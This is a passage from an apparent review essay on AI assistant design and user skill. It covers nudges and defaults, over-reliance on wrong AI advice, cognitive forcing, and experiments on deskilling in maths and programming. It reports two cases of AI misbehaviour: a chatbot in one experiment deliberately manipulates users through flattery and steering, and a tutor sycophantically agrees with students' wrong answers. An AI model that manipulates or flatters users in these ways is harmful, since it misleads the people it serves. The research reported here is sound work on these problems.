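- Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found that the gains visible after 12 months had shrunk by 36 months.

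A hint-first default asks for time and effort on every problem, so we should expect many people to drop it.

### How large is the effect after allowing for publication bias?

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies can be too high. This problem became a public dispute in 2022, after Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results on nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Nudges, such as defaults, change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open.

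*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with models that estimate how many unfavourable results went unpublished, and the average effect fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and got an average of about zero. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about climate behaviour.

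Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on the models' assumption that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a bell curve centred near zero implies that many negative results are missing. But the models can't distinguish this from a case in which most nudges have tiny positive effects and a few have large ones, because the data would look much the same. The statistics blog Data Colada had argued in 2022 that an average over such different nudges was meaningless with or without a correction.

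Replication Index also calculated that the true effects in Maier and colleagues' model have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the effects follow the model's bell curve, about a fifth of nudges would have a worthwhile effect of more than 0.3, and about an eighth would backfire by as much. So some nudges may work well even under the sceptical analysis, but a designer can't assume that a new one will.

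For assistants, the results for each type of nudge matter more than the overall average. Maier and colleagues found that changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, had a corrected effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence for and against any effect was almost evenly balanced. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. Nudges that only gave people information had a corrected effect of zero, and the data favoured no effect by about 34 to one. The correction therefore weakens the case for information more than the case for defaults, and the argument only needs defaults to work better than advice.

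Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the literature on defaults and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from it. They advised caution because the results varied so much: 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative. Their method was also simpler than later ones, so their average effect of 27 percentage points is probably optimistic for a new product. Even an effect of that size would fall well short of full coverage. If one student in twenty would switch on a study mode, making it the default would raise that to about six in twenty.

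### A default cannot do the practising

A hint, unlike an airbag, requires effort from the student. Engineers can measure an airbag's efficacy before applying the rule of efficacy times coverage, but a hint's efficacy depends on what the student does next.

Research on learning explains why the effort matters. Desirable difficulties are conditions that make studying harder at the time but make the learning last longer. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper on self-regulation, gives spacing, retrieval practice and interleaving as examples. Spacing puts time between study sessions, so students have to work to recall what they have begun to forget. Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of reading it again. Interleaving mixes different kinds of problem, so a student who meets 5/6 − 1/3 right after a multiplication problem has to realize that it needs a common denominator.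 In all three, the student has to recall something or decide what to do, and an assistant that gives the answer removes that step.

The same research helps explain why students don't notice the loss. A page of clear worked answers feels easy, and learners often take that feeling as a sign of mastery, though they are often wrong.

Not every difficulty is desirable. Xu and colleagues distinguish the effort of working through a problem from the effort of coping with a slow or cluttered interface, which only frustrates people. A student who has never heard of a common denominator also won't learn much by staring at fractions, which is a good reason for an assistant to give a hint rather than refuse to help.

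*Emotion Beyond Bias* distinguishes choices that last once made, such as joining a retirement plan, from behaviour that people must produce again each time, such as managing their own studying. It predicts that changing how a choice is presented will work for lasting choices but not for behaviour that continues to need self-control. The paper describes this prediction as untested, but it fits the fraction example well, because a hint-first setting can stay on all year while the student skips the work every night.

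Designers can sometimes remove the need for repeated effort. A patient who forgets a daily pill, for example, may be able to take a long-acting version of the drug instead. The nearest equivalent for practice is habit, since a student who gets a hint every evening may start trying problems automatically. Repeated prompts can have lasting effects. Those of home energy reports fade by only 10% to 20% a year after households stop receiving them. But habits depend on familiar surroundings, so a student who always tries first in the school's tutoring app may not do so in another app.

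This objection applies only to skills. For protection against wrong answers, the comparison with the water heater still works.

### Sensible offloading and easy exits

Almost nobody wants to be injured, but many people want to hand a task to an assistant, and often they are right to. If an assistant gave hints before answers by default, it would delay a carpenter every time he needed to cut a shelf, and only other users would benefit. The ignition interlock annoyed drivers in the same way and soon lost public support.

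Getting around a default is also much easier with an assistant. Choukhmane estimates that workers act as if changing their retirement contributions cost about $250. Opening another assistant is often free and takes a few seconds. The British gas case showed that people do not always look for a substitute when one option disappears, but chatbots are unusually close substitutes for one another. A default is harder to avoid inside a school's own homework software, or if all the major companies adopt it.

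The premises about who benefits and whether people can get around the default therefore do not hold for general-purpose assistants, at least if the default applies to everyone. They are much more plausible for a tutor that a school has chosen for children who are there to learn.

### The objection from autonomy

If an adult asks an AI assistant for an answer and gets a hint instead, the company behind the assistant has decided, without being asked, that this person ought to be learning. Interfering with people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and most people accept much more of it for children than for adults.

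The usual reply is that every assistant already has a default. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the chatbot is "not a neutral interface choice". Most chatbots give a single finished response, whereas a search engine gives several sources to compare and a spreadsheet shows its formulas. A company that makes its assistant give full answers has also chosen how people will work, even if it never considered the effect on their skills.

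This reply is right, but it doesn't justify every default. It works best when the request is vague. If a student pastes in a worksheet and writes "help", the assistant has to choose some response, and a hint fits the request as well as an answer does. If the student writes "just give me the answer", the request is clear and a hint overrides it, so the company needs a better reason, such as an instruction from the student's school.

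A company can reduce the conflict by telling people about the setting and making it easy to change. Research cited in *Emotion Beyond Bias* suggests that disclosure does little to weaken a nudge, since people were about as susceptible whether or not the researchers had told them about it. The company could also let new users choose which kind of help they want, although those who need practice may still ask for answers.

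The strength of the objection depends partly on how well defaults work. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) stresses researchers' uncertainty about which nudges are highly effective. A default that most people switch off hardly threatens their autonomy, but it also does too little good to justify much annoyance.

The other side can also appeal to autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues count competence as part of autonomy, so people who can no longer judge an assistant's work have lost some control over their own decisions. But this argument supports protecting only the skills that people need for such decisions.

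### Which skills merit protection

Buijsman and colleagues compare calculators with the automatic systems in aircraft. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because calculators are very reliable, their serious failures are easy to spot, and most people learn to handle numbers before relying on them. Pilots train regularly for the moments when automation fails. Buijsman and colleagues think AI support for important decisions is closer to the pilot's case.

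The case for protecting learners from dependence is strong even when the assistant is never wrong. A student learns to subtract fractions partly to build a sense of number that later work depends on. A reliable assistant can supply the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 but not that sense of number. This reasoning doesn't apply to everything on a syllabus, and schools stopped teaching some skills, such as using a slide rule, when few later subjects or jobs depended on them.

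A professional who must catch an assistant's errors needs skill for a different reason, and the value of that skill depends on how often the assistant fails. Suppose an assistant gets one drug dose in 1,000 wrong and a skilled nurse would notice half of these errors. Her skill prevents one error per 2,000 doses. That skill could easily be worth protecting in a hospital, where one error might kill someone, but the same rate would hardly matter for movie recommendations. As assistants improve, checking becomes less valuable, but the nurse also gets less practice at spotting errors, so the remaining ones become harder for her to catch.

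Work can sometimes be arranged so that people keep using such a skill. Buijsman and colleagues describe a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan separately, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either raised a concern, the patient went for further tests. This saved work and improved detection, and the radiologist still read every scan unaided. This arrangement comes closer than any hint to protecting a skill passively, because the practice is part of the job. Where people and AI have to work on the same task, as in much programming, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular periods of working without the AI.

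Someone who only wants the result usually has no skill that needs protecting. An accountant who asks an assistant to translate a Portuguese menu isn't trying to learn the language. Protecting the accountant from wrong answers still makes sense, for instance if they have a nut allergy, but making them practise Portuguese does not.

The same person can be in all of these positions in one day. A nursing student may calculate doses for a class in the morning, check a real dose on a ward in the afternoon and ask for a recipe in the evening. The three requests could look almost alike to an assistant, so a single default for everyone is hard to defend.

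### A version of the claim that can be tested

The lesson from injury carries over to reasoning only in a narrower form. A default can change how often people have the chance to think, but it can't make them use that chance.

Suppose students with an optional study mode see a hint before the answer on 5 of every 100 problems, and work through 4 of those 5. If showing hints first by default raises the number of problems with hints to 32, students will practice more as long as they work through more than 4 of the 32, or one in eight. That is much lower than the four in five under the optional mode, but the students who chose that mode were probably the keenest, so we can't assume that the others will work through hints as often.

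This gives a claim that a trial could test. Students will attempt more problems themselves if the assistant gives hints first by default than if it offers the same hints as an option, and their unaided performance will improve only to the extent that they attempt more. The claim is wrong if attempts do not rise because students ignore the extra hints or go elsewhere for answers. It is also wrong if attempts rise but unaided performance does not improve, or if unaided performance improves without more attempts.

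## Experiments on accepting wrong AI advice

An assistant can check its arithmetic without the user's help, but some mistakes will still get through, and only the user can catch those. Researchers have run many experiments on how to help people do this better.

In most of these experiments, participants answer questions with advice from an AI, and the researchers make sure that some of it is wrong. The researchers count how often participants follow wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject right advice (under-reliance). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. A lawyer who distrusts chatbots has still over-relied on one if she files a brief that cites court cases it made up. People can under-rely on AI because they overestimate their own ability or because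 they lost faith in a system after seeing it fail.

A remedy for over-reliance can easily make under-reliance worse. Suppose an assistant answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 80 right. A warning then makes people reject its answers 10 percentage points more often, whether the answers are right or wrong. They avoid 2 errors on the 20 wrong answers but make 8 new ones on the 80 right answers, so over-reliance falls but people make six more mistakes overall. Experimenters often make the AI wrong much more than 20% of the time, because they need enough wrong answers to measure over-reliance. This makes scepticism look more useful than it would be with a more accurate assistant.

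The experiments also usually last one session, with the AI present throughout, so they can show whether participants caught an error that day but not whether participants lost any skill.

### The first forcing designs for AI advice

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. The usual designs require people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Forcing reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the advice did.

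However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which they found frustrating and cumbersome. The Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a prediction that doctors and judges may put up with such friction because the stakes are high, while ordinary consumers will typically abandon a product that makes them think harder.

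Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people more, on average, if they had a higher need for cognition, which is the inclination to engage in effortful thinking. People with a lower need for cognition are also more likely to over-rely in the first place, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. So although forcing starts automatically, like an airbag, it may still mainly benefit careful people, as seat-belt campaigns did.

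### Notices that people read before they start

A general disclaimer requires the most effort from users, who have to remember it and apply it to each answer, but it can still have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants classified images of tissue samples from fictional patients with the help of a biased AI. One of the experiments tested whether emphasizing the AI's error rate helped. Participants took on less of the AI's bias when they were warned about its errors.

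In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short pieces, on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, while an AI suggested text. Some participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed views on matters such as religion and security. Seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of the finished pieces by an average of 20%.

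That result measures reliance rather than errors, and most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart. The notice therefore seems to have made people use the AI less overall, without helping them pick out the suggestions that reflected its values. This is harmless when someone is describing their favourite holiday, but a nurse who became equally wary of every drug dose it suggested would be in the same position as the people in the true-or-false example.

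Longer notices do not necessarily work better. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with 199 students on a Canadian university database course who could use a GPT-4 tutor. Before starting, some students had to spend at least 20 seconds on a page that showed either the tutor's full instructions or a summary of its goals. Neither page improved their scores, but students who saw the full instructions became less overconfident, and fewer of them pasted the assignment question straight into the chat.

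### Warnings inside the conversation

The same experiment tested a disclaimer telling students to check the information, which the tutor repeated at the end of every reply. Students first answered a hard question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor gave poor advice on this question, apparently because it tended to agree with whichever option a student suggested. Consulting it lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, yet they became more confident.

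Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who did not. If disclaimers had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold, so the result is only suggestive. Students with the disclaimer also changed their answers slightly less often, though this difference could easily be chance. Keeping one's first answer was a good policy because the tutor was usually wrong about the question, but the same caution might have lowered marks with a better tutor.

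Many of the students disliked having to do the checking. They wanted citations to the course material, or a guarantee from the instructor that the tutor was reliable. One wanted any mistakes to count against the tutor instead of the student. In injury-prevention terms, they were asking for passive protection.

A warning can also appear only when something seems wrong. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points. For example, it flattered them or praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than one nearby. A separate program monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and showed a question about the chatbot's last message.

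One group could dismiss the question, while another had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups read a briefing on manipulation before the conversation and got no warnings during it. One of these two also wrote an example of a manipulative message.

| Protection | Steered suggestions that participants followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
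| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning clearly worked better than no protection. Half of the unprotected participants chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that requiring a typed reply would work best. The experiment gives no sign that the extra effort helped, but it also doesn't show that typing a reply made the warning less effective, because the two groups with warnings had only 30 people each and did not differ significantly.

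The number of warnings may explain why. At the reported detection rates, each participant in these two groups would have seen about 13 warnings, roughly four of them where the researchers had planned no manipulation. People in the reply group therefore had to write to a cartoon dog about 13 times in roughly half an hour. The program accepted any text, so they probably did not think hard every time.

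The dismissable warning also worked without making people more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten planned attempts, and the warnings did not improve this. If people chose better without learning to spot manipulation, the benefit may disappear once the warnings stop.

Good timing alone does not make a warning effective. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which an AI promoted certain products to shoppers, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence. People also get used to warnings they see repeatedly, and this effect can easily go unnoticed in a one-hour experiment.

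### Expressed uncertainty

According to Bo and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that an assistant's expressions of doubt about a particular answer, such as "I'm not sure", reduced over-reliance on unreliable answers.

In principle this is better than a general disclaimer, because the doubt can appear only where people need it. Suppose the earlier assistant, which gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right, expresses doubt about 25 answers, 15 of which are wrong, and people reject only those 25. They avoid 15 errors and make 10 new ones, so they make five fewer mistakes than if they had accepted everything. But if the doubt fell on 25 answers at random, only about 5 would be wrong, and people who rejected them all would make about 15 more mistakes than if they had accepted everything.

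Expressed uncertainty is therefore only as good as the assistant's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could not yet do this reliably. Developers are responsible for improving that ability. Doing so would help users who have never thought about calibration, though they would still have to notice the assistant's doubt and act on it.

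### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they give people something to check. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

Five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues with a total of 731 participants, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarize, help explain the mixed results. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A worked solution to a long equation is easier to check than to produce, since anyone can put the answer back into the equation and see whether it holds. Checking a paragraph on tax law usually doesn't save effort, because the reader still has to read the law.

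This suggests that designers should make checking easier, which is almost the opposite of adding friction. Some evidence for this comes from *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), in which de Jong and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and another 210 to correct spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation was meant as cognitive forcing, since people had to fill in the rest themselves. People relied less on wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and less still with a full one. Perhaps they could check a full explanation faster than they could complete a partial one.

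Finishing a partial solution may give someone learning the task the practice they need. This design could therefore be the best at building skill even if it is second best at preventing errors.

### Forcing people to examine the AI's plan

Most forcing experiments use short questions with one right answer, but people often ask assistants for long documents. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on such documents by having 214 people review five AI-written drafts, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidied version of city council minutes. Each draft came with the AI's plan for writing it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

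Participants judged whether each draft was ready to use, then judged it again and wrote feedback. Between the two judgments, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if questions missed the most. Over-reliance differed significantly only between these two groups. Neither exercise clearly reduced over-reliance more than the "Proceed" button did, so this comparison doesn't fully support the paper's headline claim that identifying assumptions was the most effective way to reduce it.

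In a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly, although it ranked first in the unadjusted figures. The adjusted analysis also reversed the order of all four groups and made drafts with errors look easier to judge than drafts without them. This would happen if the analysis had counted wrong judgements instead of right ones, in which case it would support the headline finding. As published, the two analyses contradict each other, so the study is weak evidence either way.

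The exercises did not significantly change under-reliance either. But only two of the five drafts were free of errors, and one of those was a short warm-up, so the experiment was much better at detecting when people accepted bad drafts than when they rejected good ones.

Participants' opinions of the exercises differed from the 2021 pattern. They rated the double exercise as more helpful than either single one, though it did not reduce over-reliance more. In separate interviews with 12 people, only one preferred having no exercise overall. People don't always dislike friction, but their opinion of it doesn't reliably show whether it works.

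### Questions, evidence and advice on request

Forcing designs differ in what they give people to think with. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims, such as that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete. Participants gave their own answer first, then could submit it or ask for advice. Everyone therefore had two of the classic forcing designs, deciding first and advice on request, and only the style of the advice varied.

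One style gave just the key evidence. Another gave step-by-step reasoning, for example that the wall had to withstand swords and spears, so it did not need the strength of reinforced concrete. A third consisted of a probing question. For the claim that Phil Knight founded ASICS, the question was how ASICS was connected to Nike, the company he did co-found. Some of the other styles were deliberately misleading or absurd, such as advice that described the noble gases as generous members of high society.

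| Style of advice | Significant gain in accuracy | How participants ranked it |
|---|---|---|
| Key evidence stated plainly | Yes | Middle |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Yes | Middle |
| Absurd details mixed in | Yes | Not highly |
| Key facts distorted or left out | Yes | Middle |
| Misleading argument | Yes | Near the bottom |
| Distracting context | No | Top |
| Competing interpretations | No | Near the bottom |
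| Probing question | No | Middle |

Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Plain evidence and step-by-step reasoning did best, and step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Probing questions did not improve accuracy, though people spent 18 seconds longer on each claim than they did with plain evidence. Confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't help.

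The probing questions understandably failed, since someone who knows nothing about ASICS can think about its connection to Nike for a long time without finding the answer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which turning explanations into questions did help people judge whether a statement was logical. The results may differ because people can test a statement's logic using the information in front of them, whereas a question about a company's history requires facts they may not have.

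The success of the misleading and absurd advice is more suspicious. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that spotting bad advice might make people examine the claim more carefully, but they also point out that 65% of the claims were false. Anything that made people more doubtful would tend to raise their scores. Answering "false" every time would have scored 65%, which is higher than participants scored before they had any advice. Each style was also tested on a different set of five claims, and some sets may have been easier. The comparison between styles is best used as a source of ideas for larger trials.

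People in the study also asked for advice in 77% of cases, even though they had already answered, so a request button may give little protection. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 people sorted statements about food into facts and myths and could choose whether to see ChatGPT's decision and explanation. How they used ChatGPT depended on how they usually made decisions. One extra click may not deter people who habitually leave decisions to others.

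### Changing the advice itself

Cognitive forcing failed most clearly in a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that all three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of that bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

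*Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can make people defer to automation more, and it mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. Another possible reason for the failure in psychiatry is that a person who pauses to think about whether a stranger is dangerous may have no evidence to consult apart from the AI's recommendation.

In an earlier experiment on a similar problem, changing how a biased AI presented its output protected people's decisions without asking them to do anything extra. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes a web-based study in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the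 police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

Of the approaches tested in these experiments, this is about the closest to passive protection, because the designers changed the form of the advice before anyone saw it. It also worked for both clinicians and non-experts, whereas forcing has tended to help people more if they already like to think things through.

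The flag left people's own judgement alone, which protected them only because they were unbiased to begin with and judged better than the AI did. In a hospital with an accurate system and tired staff, using a flag could lead staff to ignore good recommendations.

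## Experiments that test people after the assistant is removed

When a student copies the answer 1/2 from an assistant, a teacher has to take the assistant away and set another problem to find out whether the student can subtract fractions. Several research teams have run experiments like this, in which some people practise with an assistant, others practise without one, and then everyone takes the same test alone.

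These experiments need a comparison group that practises without an assistant. Almost anyone's score drops when help is removed, so a fall from 90% to 70% doesn't show harm if people who practised alone also score 70%. Scores also depend on motivation, because someone who knows how to solve a fraction problem can still fail it if they don't make the effort.

### Fractions with answers on demand

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. About half had a sidebar assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and had been given each problem and its solution. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering incorrectly.

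People who had practised with the assistant solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while those who had practised alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The gap in solve rates is probably too large because of how the researchers excluded people. To leave out anyone who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped participants who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the assistant could solve three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. If every excluded person had got all three test problems wrong, the full groups would have averaged 55% with AI and 54% without, so in the worst case the exclusions could explain the whole gap.

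Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in an experiment with 667 new participants, who took a short pretest before anyone had an assistant. This time the researchers excluded people who got all three pretest problems wrong, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it at the same time as the assistant, so that both groups lost a source of help.

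The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%. Chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time, so some harm is likely, but the estimate is about a third of the original. The skip rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the assistant made people give up on fractions therefore comes mainly from the experiment with the uneven exclusions.

Two details may still have widened the gap. The instructions urged people without AI to take their time and use pen and paper, but encouraged the others to use the assistant. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the practice set, so people who had worked through it themselves may have partly remembered it.

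### Who asked for answers

At the end of the larger fraction experiment, most people in the AI group reported that they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

| Main use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved | Change since the pretest | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points | 13% |
| Hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | +5 points | 5% |
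| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | +11 points | 7% |
| *Practised without AI* | – | 77% | +1 point | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for answers did the damage or that asking for hints was safe. Those who ignored the assistant scored 89%, well above the 77% of people who never had one. They can't have learned from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. Likewise, some of the answer-seekers were probably weaker to begin with. All these groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems are not a very good way to identify who will later struggle with three-step ones.

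### A drop in reading scores after five questions

The third experiment tested reading instead of fractions. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions, either with or without the assistant, and then three more alone. On those three, people who had used the assistant got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the others got 89% right and skipped 1%. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

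Thirteen minutes is too short to forget how to read, but the people without AI may have learned how this type of question works by doing five of them on their own. Some of the people with AI probably also stopped trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive.

If that is right, the test partly measured a change in effort, which is neither deskilling nor failure to acquire a skill. The change might wear off by the next morning, or it might grow with daily use until people practise too little to keep their skills. We can't tell which from these experiments, because participants took the test immediately after losing the assistant.

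### Programmers learning a new tool

Studying people as they learn a tool for the first time is a cleaner test of whether they fail to acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half could consult an AI assistant that was able to write complete, correct code for both tasks. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

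The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15 percentage points. A summary by Anthropic, the maker of Claude and Tamkin's employer, gives a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for those who had used it and 67% for those who hadn't. Each group had only 26 people, so the real effect could be anything from slight to very large. The assistant didn't clearly save time. Its users took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, though four of the others failed to finish the second task.

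The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Programmers also need debugging skills to catch an assistant's mistakes.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use, each with two to seven people. Four people had the assistant write the code and pasted it in, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others began the same way but then questioned the assistant until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. Seven people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI, and finished in 22 minutes.

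The four programmers who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors had the lowest scores, at 24%, and were the slowest, at 31 minutes. The groups are far too small for firm conclusions, and the programmers chose their own methods, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Asking so often may have prevented these four from learning, or they may have asked because they were already lost.

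The pilot studies showed that people working at home can open another assistant, which is a practical difficulty for this whole method. On one recruitment platform, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues mostly relied on asking people not to use AI, so some participants may have had help on the "unaided" tests. This would tend to hide harm, especially if people who had got used to an assistant were quicker to open another.

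### A tutor that withheld the answers

All these assistants gave full answers to anyone who asked. To test whether a guardrail changes the result, researchers need to compare two versions of an assistant in the same experiment. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison with nearly a thousand high-school students. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, recalled in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that there was very little causal evidence at the time on how AI affected education.

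According to the public broadcaster KQED, the experiment took place in the fall of 2023 in grades nine to 11. Teachers first reviewed a maths lesson that they had already taught. Each classroom then practised in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

- with an ordinary chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4;
- with a tutor built on the same model, which gave hints without revealing the answer;
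- with only their notes and textbook.

Afterwards the students took an exam with no resources at all. The education news site The Hechinger Report gives the results of both stages:

| Practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Both chatbots seemed to teach very well during practice, but on the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored about one-sixth lower than students who had practiced without one. Most practice conversations with the ordinary chatbot included at least one request for a solution. The students who used it didn't notice that they had learned less.

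The hint-giving tutor removed most of this harm for whole classrooms, including students who would never have chosen hints. This is the best evidence so far that a restriction can protect learners who have not asked for protection. The students still had to work through the hints, but they could do little else with them.

However, the two chatbots differed in more than their willingness to give answers. Teachers helped design the tutor, and KQED reports that it also received the correct solutions, which kept its errors to a minimum. The ordinary chatbot had neither, so some of its users may have practised wrong methods. Part of the tutor's benefit may therefore have come from better information rather than from the guardrail.

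Students who practiced with the tutor also did no better on the exam than those who used a notebook and a textbook, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Perhaps each problem taught them less because the hints spared them the decisions that make practice useful, as research on desirable difficulties would suggest. The tutor is clearly a better choice for a school than the ordinary chatbot, but the exam scores are no reason to prefer either the tutor or no AI.

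### Guidance that students could ignore

A simpler approach is to leave the assistant unchanged and teach students to ask for hints. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI and another used GPT-4o-mini freely. A third used the same model on the same platform, but also had a training session, weekly reminders and six rules, such as asking for reasoning before answers and checking the model's output.

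The software didn't enforce these rules, so a student in the guided group who asked for the answer could get it as easily as anyone else. The guidance was therefore an active measure, closer to a seat-belt campaign than to the tutor in the high-school experiment.

The guidance changed students' behaviour somewhat. Three raters read the chats and counted how many of the six rules each student had followed. The guided students averaged 3.2 and the unrestricted students 2.4.

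The course ended with an exam two weeks after the last quiz, the only delayed test in any of these experiments. The guided group averaged 70%, and both other groups averaged 56%. A gap this large would be important if it were real, but the analysis covers only 37 students, and differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The researchers also balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random.

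A more basic problem is that the 70% comes from a group whose membership was changed after assignment. Before comparing the scores, Amanlou and colleagues switched four of the 24 students between the two groups. Two who had ignored the guidance were moved to the unrestricted group, and two unrestricted students who had behaved as if guided were moved to the guidance group. This is like judging a seat-belt campaign by comparing drivers who wear belts with drivers who don't, when Evans had shown that belted drivers were safer drivers anyway. Amanlou and colleagues accept that the comparison can't show cause and effect. To measure the effect of offering guidance, known as the intention-to-treat effect, we would need the exam scores of the groups as originally assigned.

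### An assistant that gives answers only on request

Between a guardrail and mere advice lies a default that people can override by asking. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, built such an assistant and tested it on 704 adults in Britain in August 2026. (Sebastian Maier, who co-led the study, is not the Maier who reanalysed the research on nudging.)

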